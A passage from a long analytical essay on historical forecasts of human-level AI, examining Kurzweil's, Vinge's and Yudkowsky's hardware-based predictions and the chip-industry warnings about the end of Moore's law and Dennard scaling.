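Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this equals A × B^(cd × t²). Because time is squared, growth speeds up, but much more slowly than in a double exponential. In the printed formula the growth rate rises by equal steps, so a rate of 10 per cent after ten years becomes 20 per cent after twenty and 30 per cent after thirty. In a double exponential the growth rate doubles at regular intervals, so it would go from 10 to 20 to 40 per cent over the same years.

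Solving the equation correctly does give a double exponential. Dividing both sides by W shows that the growth rate of W is k × e^(gt). Adding up that rate over time gives the logarithm of W, and so

W = W0 × exp((k/g) × e^(gt))

where W0 is a constant. Kurzweil's own correction appears in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. The error had no effect on his dates, because he had calculated those from the fitted formula, which is a genuine double exponential.

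A more serious problem is that the model and the formula are inconsistent. In the model, the growth rate of computing rises in proportion to spending. The formula has that rate rising 3.4-fold per century, or 1.2 per cent a year, so spending should have grown at about the same pace. Kurzweil expected much faster growth. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a research group's reconstruction of his argument, he assumed that yearly spending on computing would grow from over $10^11 in 2005 to $10^12 by 2030. Under the model, a tenfold rise in spending would shorten a doubling time of one year to about five weeks, whereas the formula gives ten months for 2030.

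The appendix also shows that the result depends heavily on how strongly existing knowledge speeds the growth of new knowledge. If knowledge, W, grows at a rate proportional to W, its growth is exponential. If the rate is proportional to W², knowledge becomes infinite at a definite date. Starting from W = 1, for example, the solution is 1/(1 − t), which has no finite value at t = 1. Kurzweil rejected this version because matter and energy are finite, and preferred an intermediate rate, W + W × log(W), which gives another double exponential. He justified the logarithm by analogy with networks such as the internet, whose value to each user he took to grow with the logarithm of the number of users. He had no measurements of knowledge to test these versions, so he chose between them using the same price-performance data that the model was supposed to explain.

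### Does a thousandfold error cost only nine years?

At the 2000 symposium, Edward Rothstein, another speaker, suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil replied, according to the *Information Technology Symposium*, that this would hardly matter. If his figure was too low by a factor of a thousand, the date would be nine years later. A factor of a million would delay it by seventeen years, and a factor of a billion by twenty-six.

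A factor of a thousand is ten doublings, so nine years is right if computing power doubles a little faster than once a year:

| Error in the brain figure | Kurzweil's delay | Delay by his formula | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A thousand | 9 years | 8.5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| A million | 17 years | 16 years | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |
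| A billion | 26 years | 23 years | 30 years | 45 years | 60 years |

Kurzweil's numbers are slightly more cautious than his formula. With a doubling every 18 months, close to the average rate that Nordhaus found for the years after 1940, a thousandfold error would still delay the forecast by only 15 years.

The reply assumes that the growth continues through the extra years. A billionfold error would move the date from 2023 to 2049, thirty years after Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end. The larger the possible error in the brain estimate, the more his forecast relies on technologies that did not yet exist.

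As in the other forecasts, an error in the growth rate changes the predicted date much more than an error in the estimate of the brain's computing power. Starting from the formula's value for 2000, the computing power that $1,000 buys must double about 23 times to reach 2 × 10^16 cps. It gets there in 2023 if it doubles every year, in 2034 if it doubles every 18 months, and in 2046 if it doubles every two years. Changing the doubling time from one year to two therefore delays the forecast by about as much as raising the brain estimate by a factor of eight million would at the yearly rate.

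### Kling's objection

In *Autoregressive Models*, the economist Arnold Kling (2000) criticised the extrapolation on which Kurzweil's argument depends. He explained that Kurzweil was forecasting a quantity only from its own past behaviour, using what economists call an autoregressive model. Kling had used a crude one himself to predict page views on Yahoo, and he had no objection to such models as long as the underlying causes stay the same. They become dangerous when the causes change, as they would if something else replaced the silicon chip. Kurzweil had listed several technologies that might follow the chip, but gave "no reason for those technologies to continue to obey Moore's Law".

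Kling preferred what economists call a structural model, which sets out the forces behind a trend, including demand in the case of computing. He quoted an industry joke that Andy Grove of Intel works out how to create more computing power and Bill Gates of Microsoft works out how to use it up. Once Gates can no longer persuade people to buy software that needs faster machines, Grove has no reason to pay for the next generation of chips. Kling thought this point might already have come in 2000. He also doubted that people could absorb new technology ever faster, since reviewers already expected many gadgets to be obsolete within a year.

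Kurzweil's best answer to the main objection is historical. Computing had already gone through four changes of the kind that Kling thought should break the trend, and it kept getting cheaper each time. That record earns the trend more trust than it would deserve if it had never survived such a change. Kurzweil also gave a plausible explanation, based on incentives, for why a successor tends to appear. Replying in 2011 to similar criticism from Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, he argued that research on the next paradigm intensifies as the end of the current one comes into view.

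The dates in his chart give him some support. Engineers invented the transistor in 1947, and the first transistor computer on the chart dates from 1958. The integrated circuit appeared around 1958, and the first computer on the chart to use it dates from 1968. A new technology that worked in laboratories in 2000 could have been ready well before 2019 if it took as long.

But four successes are a small sample, and they show only that physics allowed something better each time. Strong incentives can motivate a search for a new technology, but they don't guarantee that one exists. Nor do the past changes give a reason to expect a new technology to improve at the same rate as the old one, since by Kurzweil's own account the doubling time had fallen from three years to one. In the Scientific American article, he answered the charge of unjustified extrapolation by saying that an evolutionary process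 improves its own means of evolving, and that its resources are "essentially without limit". That may explain why progress continues in some form, but not why the price of computing should halve every year, which is what Kling had asked.

Kurzweil's reply about demand was better. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, which answers the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's complaints about software, he argued that computers could have responded instantly if users had been willing to stop asking for new functions. Users always wanted more, so software always stayed at the limit of what the hardware could do. This fits the history of personal computers up to 2000, though it is again an observation about the past.

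When he later discussed Tuomi's work, Kling wrote that the data tended to show a doubling time "perhaps closer to three years", which would matter a great deal for Kurzweil's long-range predictions. At that rate the 23 doublings from 2000 would take until 2069, and if the brain figure were a thousand times too low, reaching the true figure would take another 30 years.

### The forecasts of 2005 and 2024

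In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil lowered his brain figure to 10^16 cps, his estimate for reproducing what each region of the brain does. He estimated that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take 10^19 cps, assuming 100 events per second at each of 10^14 connections and 1,000 calculations per event. His unchanged formula reaches the first figure in late 2022 and the second in 2031. He kept 2023 as the date for a $1,000 machine. The 2008 article nevertheless went back to the old figure of 2 × 10^16 and the date of 2020.

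The main text of the 2005 book is more cautious than its appendix. According to AI Impacts, the main text predicts that $1,000 will buy 10^17 cps in the early 2030s, whereas the appendix's formula reaches that level at the end of 2025. In the early 2030s, a year's spending of $10^12 would buy 10^26 cps, as much as ten billion human brains. Kurzweil did not think this would be enough for what he called the Singularity, a change so rapid and deep that it breaks the continuity of human history. He dated the Singularity to 2045. According to AI Impacts, that date seemed to combine extrapolated hardware with a guess about how much computing large-scale social disruption would take.

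He also predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge questions a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept 2029 as the date for human-level AI. By then he had cut his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^14 cps, the figure Moravec had published in 1998. According to the 2001 formula, $1,000 should have bought that much computing power in 2016, seven years before he had originally forecast hardware equivalent to the brain.

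Kurzweil thus lowered the requirement 200-fold without changing his date for AI. This is consistent with his view that brain-equivalent hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". He had expected the software to come mostly from studying the brain, with better scanners and eventually with microscopic robots in its blood vessels, and he allowed until 2029 for this. His formula describes only the price of computing, so he could not use it to estimate how long the software would take.

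## Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky: machines that speed up their own hardware

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil mostly asked when people would build a computer as powerful as the brain. Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky were more interested in what would happen once computers could design their own successors. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, had raised the question in the 1960s. He argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that such a machine would be built before the end of the twentieth century.

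### Vinge's window

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) used the name "Singularity" for the change that greater-than-human intelligence would bring. He saw four ways to reach it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend on better hardware, and hardware had improved along "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, "based largely on this trend". The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge committed himself to dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

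Vinge did not estimate the brain's computing power himself. He reported on a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992, where most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. That range, 2002 to 2032, is almost the same as Vinge's window.

Vinge's view of software suggests later dates. He thought writing the programs would involve many false starts, so AI would probably have to wait for hardware "substantially more powerful than humans' natural equipment". If "substantially" means a hundredfold, the hardware would need between six and seven more doublings. At 18 months each, these would take about ten years, and the range would become 2012 to 2042. He also mentioned a possibility he called far-fetched, that a weaker computer could run a human-level mind very slowly.

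### The case Vinge allowed against himself

Vinge's main reason for doubt also came from the workshop. One minority there thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case computers might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. If so, Vinge wrote, the Singularity might never happen.

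A shortfall of that size would not by itself prevent it. Ten orders of magnitude are 33 doublings, which take 50 years at 18 months each and 66 years at two years each, so computers would still match the brain between 2042 and 2058. Vinge's "never" also depends on his prediction that computer performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. He did not explain how the shortfall and the leveling off were connected. Presumably, computers so far below the brain could not take over the designers' work before it became too complex for people. People would then have some very powerful hardware but could not improve it further.

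In this scenario, the hardware trend can continue only with something like AI, whereas other forecasters relied on the trend to produce AI. On the Extropians list in July 1998, Bryan Moss similarly suggested that programmers would need AI just to keep up the current growth in software complexity.

Vinge continued to take this possibility seriously. In 1998, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Thirteen did, and a two-week debate followed on the Extropians list in September. When asked to bet, Vinge ranked a very sudden takeoff as the most likely outcome, followed by no Singularity at all because people never learn to manage the complexity of software.

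### Doubling times that shrink

Vinge expected a runaway but did not calculate how fast it would go. Yudkowsky did, in an essay that he first published in 1996 and revised for years. The version of May 2001, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, has a tagline that asks "what happens when computer-based AIs are doing the research?" Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, quotes the argument at length:

1. Human researchers double the speed of computers every two years. At that rate, computers reach human equivalence in about 2035.
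2. Programs as able as human researchers then take over the research. They need two years for the next doubling.
3. They move to the new computers and think twice as fast. The following doubling again takes two years of work as they experience it, but only one year on the calendar.
4. The next one takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on.

The total time is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

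After n doublings, 4 − 4/2^n years have passed, a total that approaches four but never reaches it. Computing power therefore becomes infinite four years after the programs take over, or in about 2039. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Vinge had borrowed the word to describe a point beyond which existing models fail, and he did not claim that anything would become infinite.

The sum is always twice the length of the first doubling. When Yudkowsky posted a short version to the Extropians list in November 1996, Michael Lorrey objected that computing power doubled every 18 months, not every two years, which would shorten the wait from four years to three. With two-year doublings, computing power would become infinite after 2.9 years if the programs moved to faster hardware continuously instead of once per doubling. Kurzweil considered and rejected this kind of growth in his own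 feedback model.

### What the series assumes

The calculation works only if thinking is the only thing that takes time. By the twentieth doubling, the programs would have about two minutes to design a new generation of computers, test it, manufacture it and move in. It also assumes that each doubling requires no more thought than the last. Changing either assumption changes the result:

| Assumption | First four doublings, in years | Result |
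| --- | --- | --- |
| Only thinking takes time, and each doubling needs the same amount | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Infinite speed after 4 years |
| Each doubling needs 1.5 times as much thought as the last | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | Infinite speed after 8 years |
| Each doubling needs twice as much thought | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Steady doubling every two years |
| Each doubling needs three times as much thought | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | Growth slows down |
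| The same amount of thought, but one year of each doubling goes on factories and tests | 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.1 | Settles at a doubling every year |

In the last row, even infinitely fast thinkers could only halve the doubling time, because they would still have to wait a year for each new generation of chips.

Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to get around the wait for factories by quickly producing huge amounts of computing power. He relied on Eric Drexler for this and claimed only "the good amateur's grasp" of the subject. Hal Finney, a regular on the list, was sceptical about nanotechnology in the short term. He argued that engineers would need a molecular assembler, a machine that builds things atom by atom, to build the first assembler. Building the first one would take millions of accurately placed atoms, and he saw little progress since researchers had spelled out "IBM" with single atoms.

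Before Yudkowsky posted his series, Hanson had written that smarter beings could take longer over each improvement than their predecessors did if getting smarter became harder fast enough. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (1996) that "recursive Moore's Law" would outpace any task's difficulty, however steeply it rose.

That reply assumes what Hanson was asking about. The programs could fit unlimited thinking time into four years, and so finish any task that takes a finite amount of thought, only if each hardware doubling kept taking two years of thought. Designing hardware is one of the tasks that might get harder, and if the work doubles each time, the acceleration disappears. Hanson answered the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that the two "subjective years" needed an argument. Yudkowsky later came to treat this question as central. In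 *New report*, which announced his 2013 paper on the intelligence explosion, he described it as the question of what returns an intelligence gets from investing in its own improvement.

In 1998 Hanson argued from history that, over the previous half century, the rate of improvement in computers had not risen in proportion to the number of people working on them, though he had no figures and asked the list for some. He also doubted that assigning many people to computer research in 1700 would have achieved much, or that doubling the number of researchers next year would double the rate of progress. These examples show that more researchers do not bring proportionally faster progress. They are weaker evidence about faster researchers, because one person thinking twice as fast does not have to coordinate with a second person.

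### A loop that already existed

Several people on the list objected that computers were already helping to design computers. William Kitchen listed tools such as programs that lay out circuits, check them against design rules and simulate their behavior. The number of designers had also grown considerably. The intelligence applied to computer design had therefore been increasing for decades, and had produced a roughly constant doubling time. Kitchen expected intelligent machines to shorten the doubling time but not to make it keep shrinking. Damien Sullivan made the same argument in 1998 and saw no reason why the next step should be "explosive, as opposed to exponential". Finney thought this feedback was the reason growth was exponential.

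Yudkowsky could answer that human designers had always thought at the same speed, and that replacing them removes the last fixed part of the loop. This is a fair reply, but it weakens his use of the historical record. Human designers had tools that became faster every year relative to their own thinking. A program that thinks twice as fast, on a computer twice as fast, has tools that are no faster relative to its thinking than before. That people managed a doubling every two years therefore does not show that sped-up programs would manage one in every two years of their own time.

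Yudkowsky conceded in his September 1998 reply to Hanson that the scenario "does not describe a plausible situation". He acknowledged that nothing justified an endless series of equal doublings, or the assumption that AIs would have exactly human abilities, and said he had meant the scenario to illustrate positive feedback. He still called it a "least-case argument", because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought.

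Hanson replied that the calculation might be far too optimistic in other respects, so Yudkowsky would have to defend it before anyone accepted it as a lower bound. Hanson was right, because the calculation left out factories and rising difficulty as well as nanotechnology, and so could be wrong in either direction. Yudkowsky declined to provide a more formal model. He wrote that he could fit a graph to past trends, but it would be "a statistical lie".

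### Faster chips for the same mind

Bostrom's version needs fewer assumptions, because unchanged human-level software moves to faster hardware and the AI doesn't have to contribute to chip design. Yudkowsky's series reaches infinity after four years. If hardware speed doubles every 18 months, Bostrom's AI thinks about six times as fast as a person by then, and about a hundred times as fast after ten years.

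This avoids the question of how hard it is for machines to improve themselves, but it still requires ordinary hardware growth to continue after AI arrives, possibly beyond the point where Bostrom trusted Moore's law.

It also produces only Bostrom's weak superintelligence, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". Vinge doubted that speed alone could achieve much more, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. A fast human-level mind has better prospects than a fast dog, since people do make scientific discoveries given enough time. But speed would help it least with work that depends on experiments or construction, because physical work doesn't speed up when thinking does, which is also why factories slow Yudkowsky's series.

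### Could weaker hardware be enough?

All these scenarios start from a machine with about the brain's computing power. Bostrom thought that clever programming might reduce the requirement, but probably not below about 10^14 ops. Eugene Leitl, replying to Yudkowsky in 1996, estimated that a personal computer of the day was equivalent to only about 100 neurons running at biological speed. Matching a brain of 10^11 neurons would then take 30 doublings, or 45 years at 18 months each. At Moravec's conversion rate of 1,000 instructions per neuron per second, the same computer would have been equivalent to tens of thousands of neurons. Leitl also denied that computing power was still doubling every two years, pointing out that the speed at which processors could fetch data from memory was hardly rising.

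Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, considered a much wider range for what he called a seed AI, a program that understands its own code well enough to rewrite it. If human programmers turned out to be more efficient than the process that wires the brain, a seed AI might reach human-level ability with a tenth of the brain's computing power. He thought the internet of 1998 might be enough for this, or a single supercomputer twenty years later. If programmers were much less efficient, even a crude seed AI might need a hundred times the brain's power.

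Yudkowsky described the AI's progress in terms of its intelligence, the efficiency of its code, and the power of its hardware. A more intelligent AI can write more efficient code, which makes it more intelligent on the same machine. The process sustains itself if each gain produces another at least as large, but the AI gets stuck if the gains get smaller. Hardware power stays fixed in the short term, increases slowly with Moore's law, and increases sharply only once the AI is intelligent enough to advance technology itself. The shrinking doubling times in his earlier essay therefore come only after the AI has improved its software.

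An AI that needed a hundred times the brain's power would arrive late, but if it then learned to use its hardware as efficiently as the brain does, its old abilities would take up only one per cent of the machine. It could use the rest to become more intelligent. An AI that ran on a tenth of the brain's power would arrive early but have no spare capacity. Yudkowsky thought this second AI might stay at human level through two or three more doublings of hardware, and put the longest possible delay at ten years. He also thought that self-improvement almost certainly required some minimum computing power, but nobody knew how much.

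He was more confident when he wrote about his own abilities. In the 1998 exchange with Hanson, he said that with hardware equal to the brain and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce an AI of superhuman scientific ability within five years. With substantially less computing power, using a large part of the existing internet, it would probably take ten. He concluded that humanity had "passed the point of no return in 1996". This forecast depends on his faith in his own design and has little connection with the 2035 date he had derived from the hardware trend.

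By 2002 Yudkowsky was writing for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit organisation that hoped to build a seed AI, and he had become more careful. He thought that a person might have between a million and several hundred million times the processing power of a personal computer. At 18 months per doubling, personal computers would close a millionfold gap in 2032 and a hundred-millionfold gap in 2042. But an AI project would not have to wait for cheaper chips, because one impressive result could attract enough money to buy hundreds of times as much hardware. He also estimated that the brain's prefrontal capacity had grown sixfold, relative to that of other primates, in the five million years since *Australopithecus*, while computing power would grow sixfold in 3.9 years under Moore's law.

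Yudkowsky still believed that an AI could begin improving its own code well before it matched a person. Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, already outdid human programmers at some kinds of optimisation simply because they were faster and could not get bored. But he now warned that self-improvement was not an easy way to get an AI in the first place. A program with little intelligence would make only small improvements and then stop, so people would have to do most of the early work. At some later point in its development, the AI would be able to continue without its programmers, but he admitted that he had no idea where that point was.

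## Warnings that chip progress would end, and the limits set by physics

All of these forecasts, including the ones in which machines take over the design of computers, depend on computing continuing to get cheaper for another ten to thirty years. Many chip engineers doubted that it would. Moravec describes a wave of articles in 1996, in scientific magazines and national newspapers, suggesting that electronics might have only a decade of progress left. Chip makers then detailed the obstacles in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), an official forecast with new editions in 1999 and 2001.

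### The obstacles

A transistor on a chip is a switch. A voltage on one part, the gate, lets current flow through a strip of silicon underneath, and a thin layer of insulator separates the gate from the silicon. Smaller transistors switch faster, use less energy and take up less room, so the industry made most of its progress by shrinking them. Warnings that this progress would end were based on obstacles that might make the next round of shrinking fail.

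Manufacturers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. Light spreads as it passes the edges of the pattern, so details much smaller than its wavelength blur together. In *Keynote Transcript*, a lecture to chip designers, Moore (2003) recalled that he had expected details to shrink no further than one micrometre, about two wavelengths of visible light. After the industry moved to ultraviolet, he expected the limit to be a quarter of a micrometre. By 2003 factories were using light with a wavelength of 0.193 micrometres, and engineers could print lines about a quarter as wide as that wavelength. They used coatings that respond so sharply to brightness that even a blurred image produces a clean edge.

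Printing much finer lines on chips would require light with a shorter wavelength. The main candidate was extreme ultraviolet, or EUV, with a wavelength of about 15 nanometres. Every material absorbs it, even air, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors, each with about 88 layers, instead of lenses.

The insulator was also getting too thin. A thinner layer gives the gate better control of the current. In the late 1960s Moore was convinced that layers thinner than 100 nanometres would be too uneven to work, but by 2003 they were down to about two. At that thickness some electrons pass straight through, because they behave partly like waves. This effect, called tunnelling, makes the transistor waste current, and the leak grows roughly tenfold with each fifth of a nanometre removed. The ITRS's *Process Integration, Devices, & Structures* (1999) ranks the insulator and gate as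 the most pressing problem in shrinking transistors further. One remedy was to replace the silicon dioxide insulator with a "high-k" material, which has the same electrical effect in a thicker layer. Moore showed an experimental version that leaked a hundred times less.

Signals travel more slowly along thinner wires. The delay along a wire is proportional to its resistance multiplied by its capacitance, the charge needed to raise its voltage by one volt. Halving a wire's width and height quadruples its resistance per millimetre, while its capacitance per millimetre stays about the same if the gaps between wires shrink in proportion. A signal crossing the whole chip therefore takes four times as long, while the transistors have become faster. Manufacturers were replacing aluminium wires with copper, which conducts better. But copper needs a lining to stop it spreading into the insulator,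 and the lining takes up part of the wire. According to Burggraaf (2000), in *1999 ITRS*, engineers would need linings of zero thickness by 2008.

Heat was a problem for the whole chip. Moore said that processors already gave off as much heat as a fairly bright light bulb, and that he did not want a kilowatt in his laptop. The power lost through leaking current worried him more, because it was rising steeply.

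The random placement of atoms sets another limit. Manufacturers add small numbers of atoms called dopants to the silicon to set the voltage at which a transistor turns on. They can control the average number of dopant atoms but not where each one lands. If a region contains N dopant atoms on average, the actual number typically varies by about the square root of N. That is one per cent for 10,000 atoms but ten per cent for 100, so as transistors shrink, those of the same design start to behave differently. One engineer told Burggraaf that there might eventually be only a few dopant atoms across the length of a gate.

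The last obstacle was money. Fixmer (2002), in *Internet Insight*, cites Moore's 1995 observation that the cost of making chips doubles every three years. At that rate, a factory that cost $2 billion in 1997 (Bostrom's figure) would cost $128 billion in 2015. Fixmer thought even the largest chip makers might run out of capital around then, before silicon reached its physical limits. Moravec replied that cheaper factories could make the same chips, but in smaller numbers and at a higher price. This is true, but it doesn't support a forecast of how much computing $1,000 will buy, because the chips would be more expensive.

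### The roadmap and its dates

American chip makers published their first roadmap in 1992, and by 2001 companies from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan were taking part. Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, who excerpted the 2001 edition for a computing magazine, mention 839 experts. The contributors listed what chips would require in each period over the next 15 years. They coloured an entry white if manufacturers had a solution, yellow if manufacturers were working on one, and red if nobody knew of one.

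The contributors had started from Moore's law and asked what the industry would have to achieve to stay on the curve, so their figures are not independent evidence that it would. Some readers treated them as such evidence anyway. The ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (2001) calls it "a serious mistake" to treat a number as certain regardless of its colour.

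In the 1999 edition, so many entries after 2005 were red that engineers spoke of a wall. Paolo Gargini of Intel, who chaired the roadmap committee, told Burggraaf that he saw no limitations for five years. After that, manufacturers would have to replace the insulator and the gate material, both in use since the 1960s. Changes of that size normally took ten years or more. Gargini described this as "simply the end of the present scaling approach", not the end of the industry.

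The 2001 edition of the roadmap moved the wall closer because companies were shrinking transistors faster than planned. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, quotes the edition's finding that the industry could reach the wall as early as 2003. The roadmap's contributors expected new materials to extend the existing design for another 5 to 10 years, and most known techniques to be at or near their limits in 10 to 15. In a talk, Andrew Kahng, a chip design researcher who worked on the roadmap, gave a more relaxed definition of a red entry, which could also mean something that "requires billions of dollars in R&D investment" (Kahng 2002).

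Moore expected transistors of the usual design to work down to about 30 nanometres. Each generation reduced dimensions to 0.7 of their previous size, so three generations would shrink the 90 nanometres of 2003 to about 31. At two or three years per generation, that would take six to nine years, though Moore said "ten, plus or minus two". He expected progress to slow gradually rather than stop abruptly.

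The warnings continued after 2005. Silicon UK's *Prediction Accurate, 44 Years Later* reports that in 2009 Moore gave silicon "maybe five" more good years. Some years later, SemiWiki described an ITRS chart in which the gate stopped getting shorter in 2021, mainly because further shrinking would cost too much.

| Forecast | Year made | What would reach its limit | Expected date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
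| Bostrom | 1997 | The silicon technology of the day | About 2007 |
| ITRS | 1999 | The existing insulator and gate | 2005 |
| ITRS | 2001 | The existing design with new materials | 2006 to 2011 |
| Fixmer | 2002 | Silicon transistors | About 2015 |
| Moore | 2003 | Transistors of the usual design | 2011 to 2015 |
| Moore | 2009 | Silicon chips | About 2014 |
| ITRS | 2015 | The length of the gate | 2021 |

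Most of these dates fall five to thirteen years after the forecast. A major new process took about ten years to develop, so engineers knew roughly what they would be making over that period but had little idea what would follow. Moore said in 2003 that the industry could see as far ahead as it ever had. A predicted limit ten years away may therefore reflect how far ahead engineers could plan more than the properties of silicon.

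### The false alarm of the 1970s

Moravec argued that similar warnings had proved wrong before. In the mid-1970s, when a chip held about ten thousand components and its finest details were approaching three micrometres, experienced engineers wrote many articles predicting the end of progress, for much the same reasons as in 1996. Instead, progress sped up. According to Moravec, solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, but factory engineers had barely noticed them while perfecting established processes. When the need became acute, companies spent enormous sums to bring those solutions into production. He concluded that such obstacles can be overcome when there is sufficient financial incentive.

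Bostrom also thought that the difficulties looked worse to people who worked on them every day.

The episode shows that a list of unsolved problems is poor evidence that progress is about to stop. Such a list leaves out solutions its writers haven't heard of. Publishing it also helps direct money towards solving the problems, which is partly why the ITRS contributors compiled theirs.

It is weaker evidence of how likely the next alarm is to be false. For someone who starts with no idea how reliable such alarms are, Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate. After n false alarms and no true ones, the chance that the next is false is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is two in three after one false alarm. Moravec needed progress to last for three more decades. There might well be two more alarms in that time, and the chance that both would be false is only one in two. If Moore's mistaken limits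 for line width (twice) and insulator thickness also count as false alarms, the chance that the next one is false rises to five in six.

But the rule treats every alarm as alike, and they were not. Several of the solutions that Moravec lists for the 1970s could work only so many times:

| Problem in the mid-1970s | Solution | Position around 2003 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Details nearly as small as the wavelength of light | Light of shorter wavelength | Lines a quarter as wide as the wavelength |
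| Random variation in dopant atoms | More precise ways of implanting them | Numbers too small for precision to help much |
| Too much heat | Lower voltages and better heat sinks | Voltage close to the lowest practical value |
| Memory lost to radiation | Packaging without radioactive material | Still effective |

Manufacturers had thinned the insulator about fiftyfold since Moore's calculation in the 1960s. They could not thin it fiftyfold again, because it would then be thinner than an atom. A method's past successes are weak evidence that it will keep working when each success brings it closer to a limit.

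### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Lowering the voltage was the first of these methods to stop working. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink transistors without making the chip hotter. Each time a transistor switches, it uses energy proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage. A chip's power is that energy times the number of transistors and the clock speed, which is the number of cycles per second. Under Dennard's rules, engineers reduce every dimension and the voltage to 0.7 times their previous values in each generation. Twice as many transistors then fit into the same area and run 1.4 times as fast, for the same power.

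This works only as long as the voltage keeps falling:

| Change per generation | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed, clock speeds up | Voltage and clock fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance of each | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per unit of area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

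If the voltage stays fixed and the clock speed rises, each generation of chips gives off twice as much heat per unit of area as the last, or 32 times as much after five generations. If the clock speed also stays fixed, the heat per unit of area still rises by 40 per cent per generation, unless some transistors sit idle.

The voltage stopped falling because transistors never switch off completely. Each turns on at a threshold voltage, but below it some electrons still have enough thermal energy to get across. Lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt increases this leakage at least tenfold. Design & Reuse's *Solutions to CMOS scaling limits are appearing, conference hears* reports that the IBM engineer Tak Ning put the lowest practical threshold at about 0.3 volts and thought a chip needs about three times its threshold to run well, or roughly one volt.

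Moore also suspected that chip voltages could not fall below about one volt, though he warned his audience that he had been wrong about other limits. His estimate proved about right. Chips had gone from 12 volts to 5 and then steadily lower. Keast (2006), in a talk from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, calculated that the drop from 5 volts to 1 had by itself cut power 25-fold. He expected voltage to fall only by half over the next 15 years, which would cut power fourfold. He also reported that the insulator had stopped getting thinner in 2003, at 1.2 nanometres, or three to four layers of atoms. Processor speeds had stalled for the first time in 35 years, and no processor had passed 4 GHz, or four billion ticks per second.

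Engineers had known about the leak for thirty years. Dennard's 1974 paper mentions that it does not improve as transistors shrink. According to the LessWrong comment, he and two colleagues concluded in 1995 that leaks would cause few problems until 2004, the last year they considered. Yet the industry did not foresee how sharply clock speeds would level off. Kahng's slides show that the official 2001 roadmap had them doubling every three years until 2010. At that rate, Intel's fastest processors for personal computers, which ran at 2 GHz in 2001, would have reached 16 GHz by 2010, but they were still below 4 GHz.

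Transhumanists noticed the slowdown in chip progress. In October 2004, Intel cancelled its planned 4 GHz Pentium 4, and Kevin Freels posted to the Extropians list under the subject line *A slow down in Moore's law?* Weisgerber (2004) replied in the same thread that it was "time to remind people again" of Tuomi's 2002 paper and copied out its abstract. Tuomi denied that the usual versions of the law had ever held. That claim did not explain why clock speeds had stalled, and Weisgerber did not mention heat or voltage.

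The end of Dennard scaling undermined Kurzweil's theoretical case for a yearly doubling, which depended on components doubling in both speed and number every two years. Without the gain in speed, the same reasoning gives a doubling every two years.

The stall was less serious for AI than for ordinary software. A program whose steps must follow one another gains nothing from a second processor. But Bostrom had pointed out in 1997 that the brain works in parallel, so a large number of moderately fast processors would be enough to imitate it. Transistor counts kept growing after Dennard scaling ended, and designers used the extra transistors to build more processors instead of faster ones.

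### Which successors arrived

Moravec and Bostrom both listed technologies that might continue progress in computing beyond the limits of the silicon chip, some meant to improve the chip and others to replace it.

| Technology | Position around 2000 | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-k insulators | In research since the mid-1990s | Intel sold chips with them from 2007 |
| Gates wrapped around the channel on three sides | Experimental | Intel sold them from 2012 |
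| Extreme ultraviolet light | Prototype machine | Mass production from about 2019 |
| Stacked circuits | Early development | Common in memory chips from the mid-2010s |
| Many processors working in parallel | Normal in supercomputers | Normal in personal computers from about 2005 |
| Single-electron devices | Mostly worked only near absolute zero | No general-purpose processors |
| Carbon nanotube logic | Individual devices | A test processor in 2019 |

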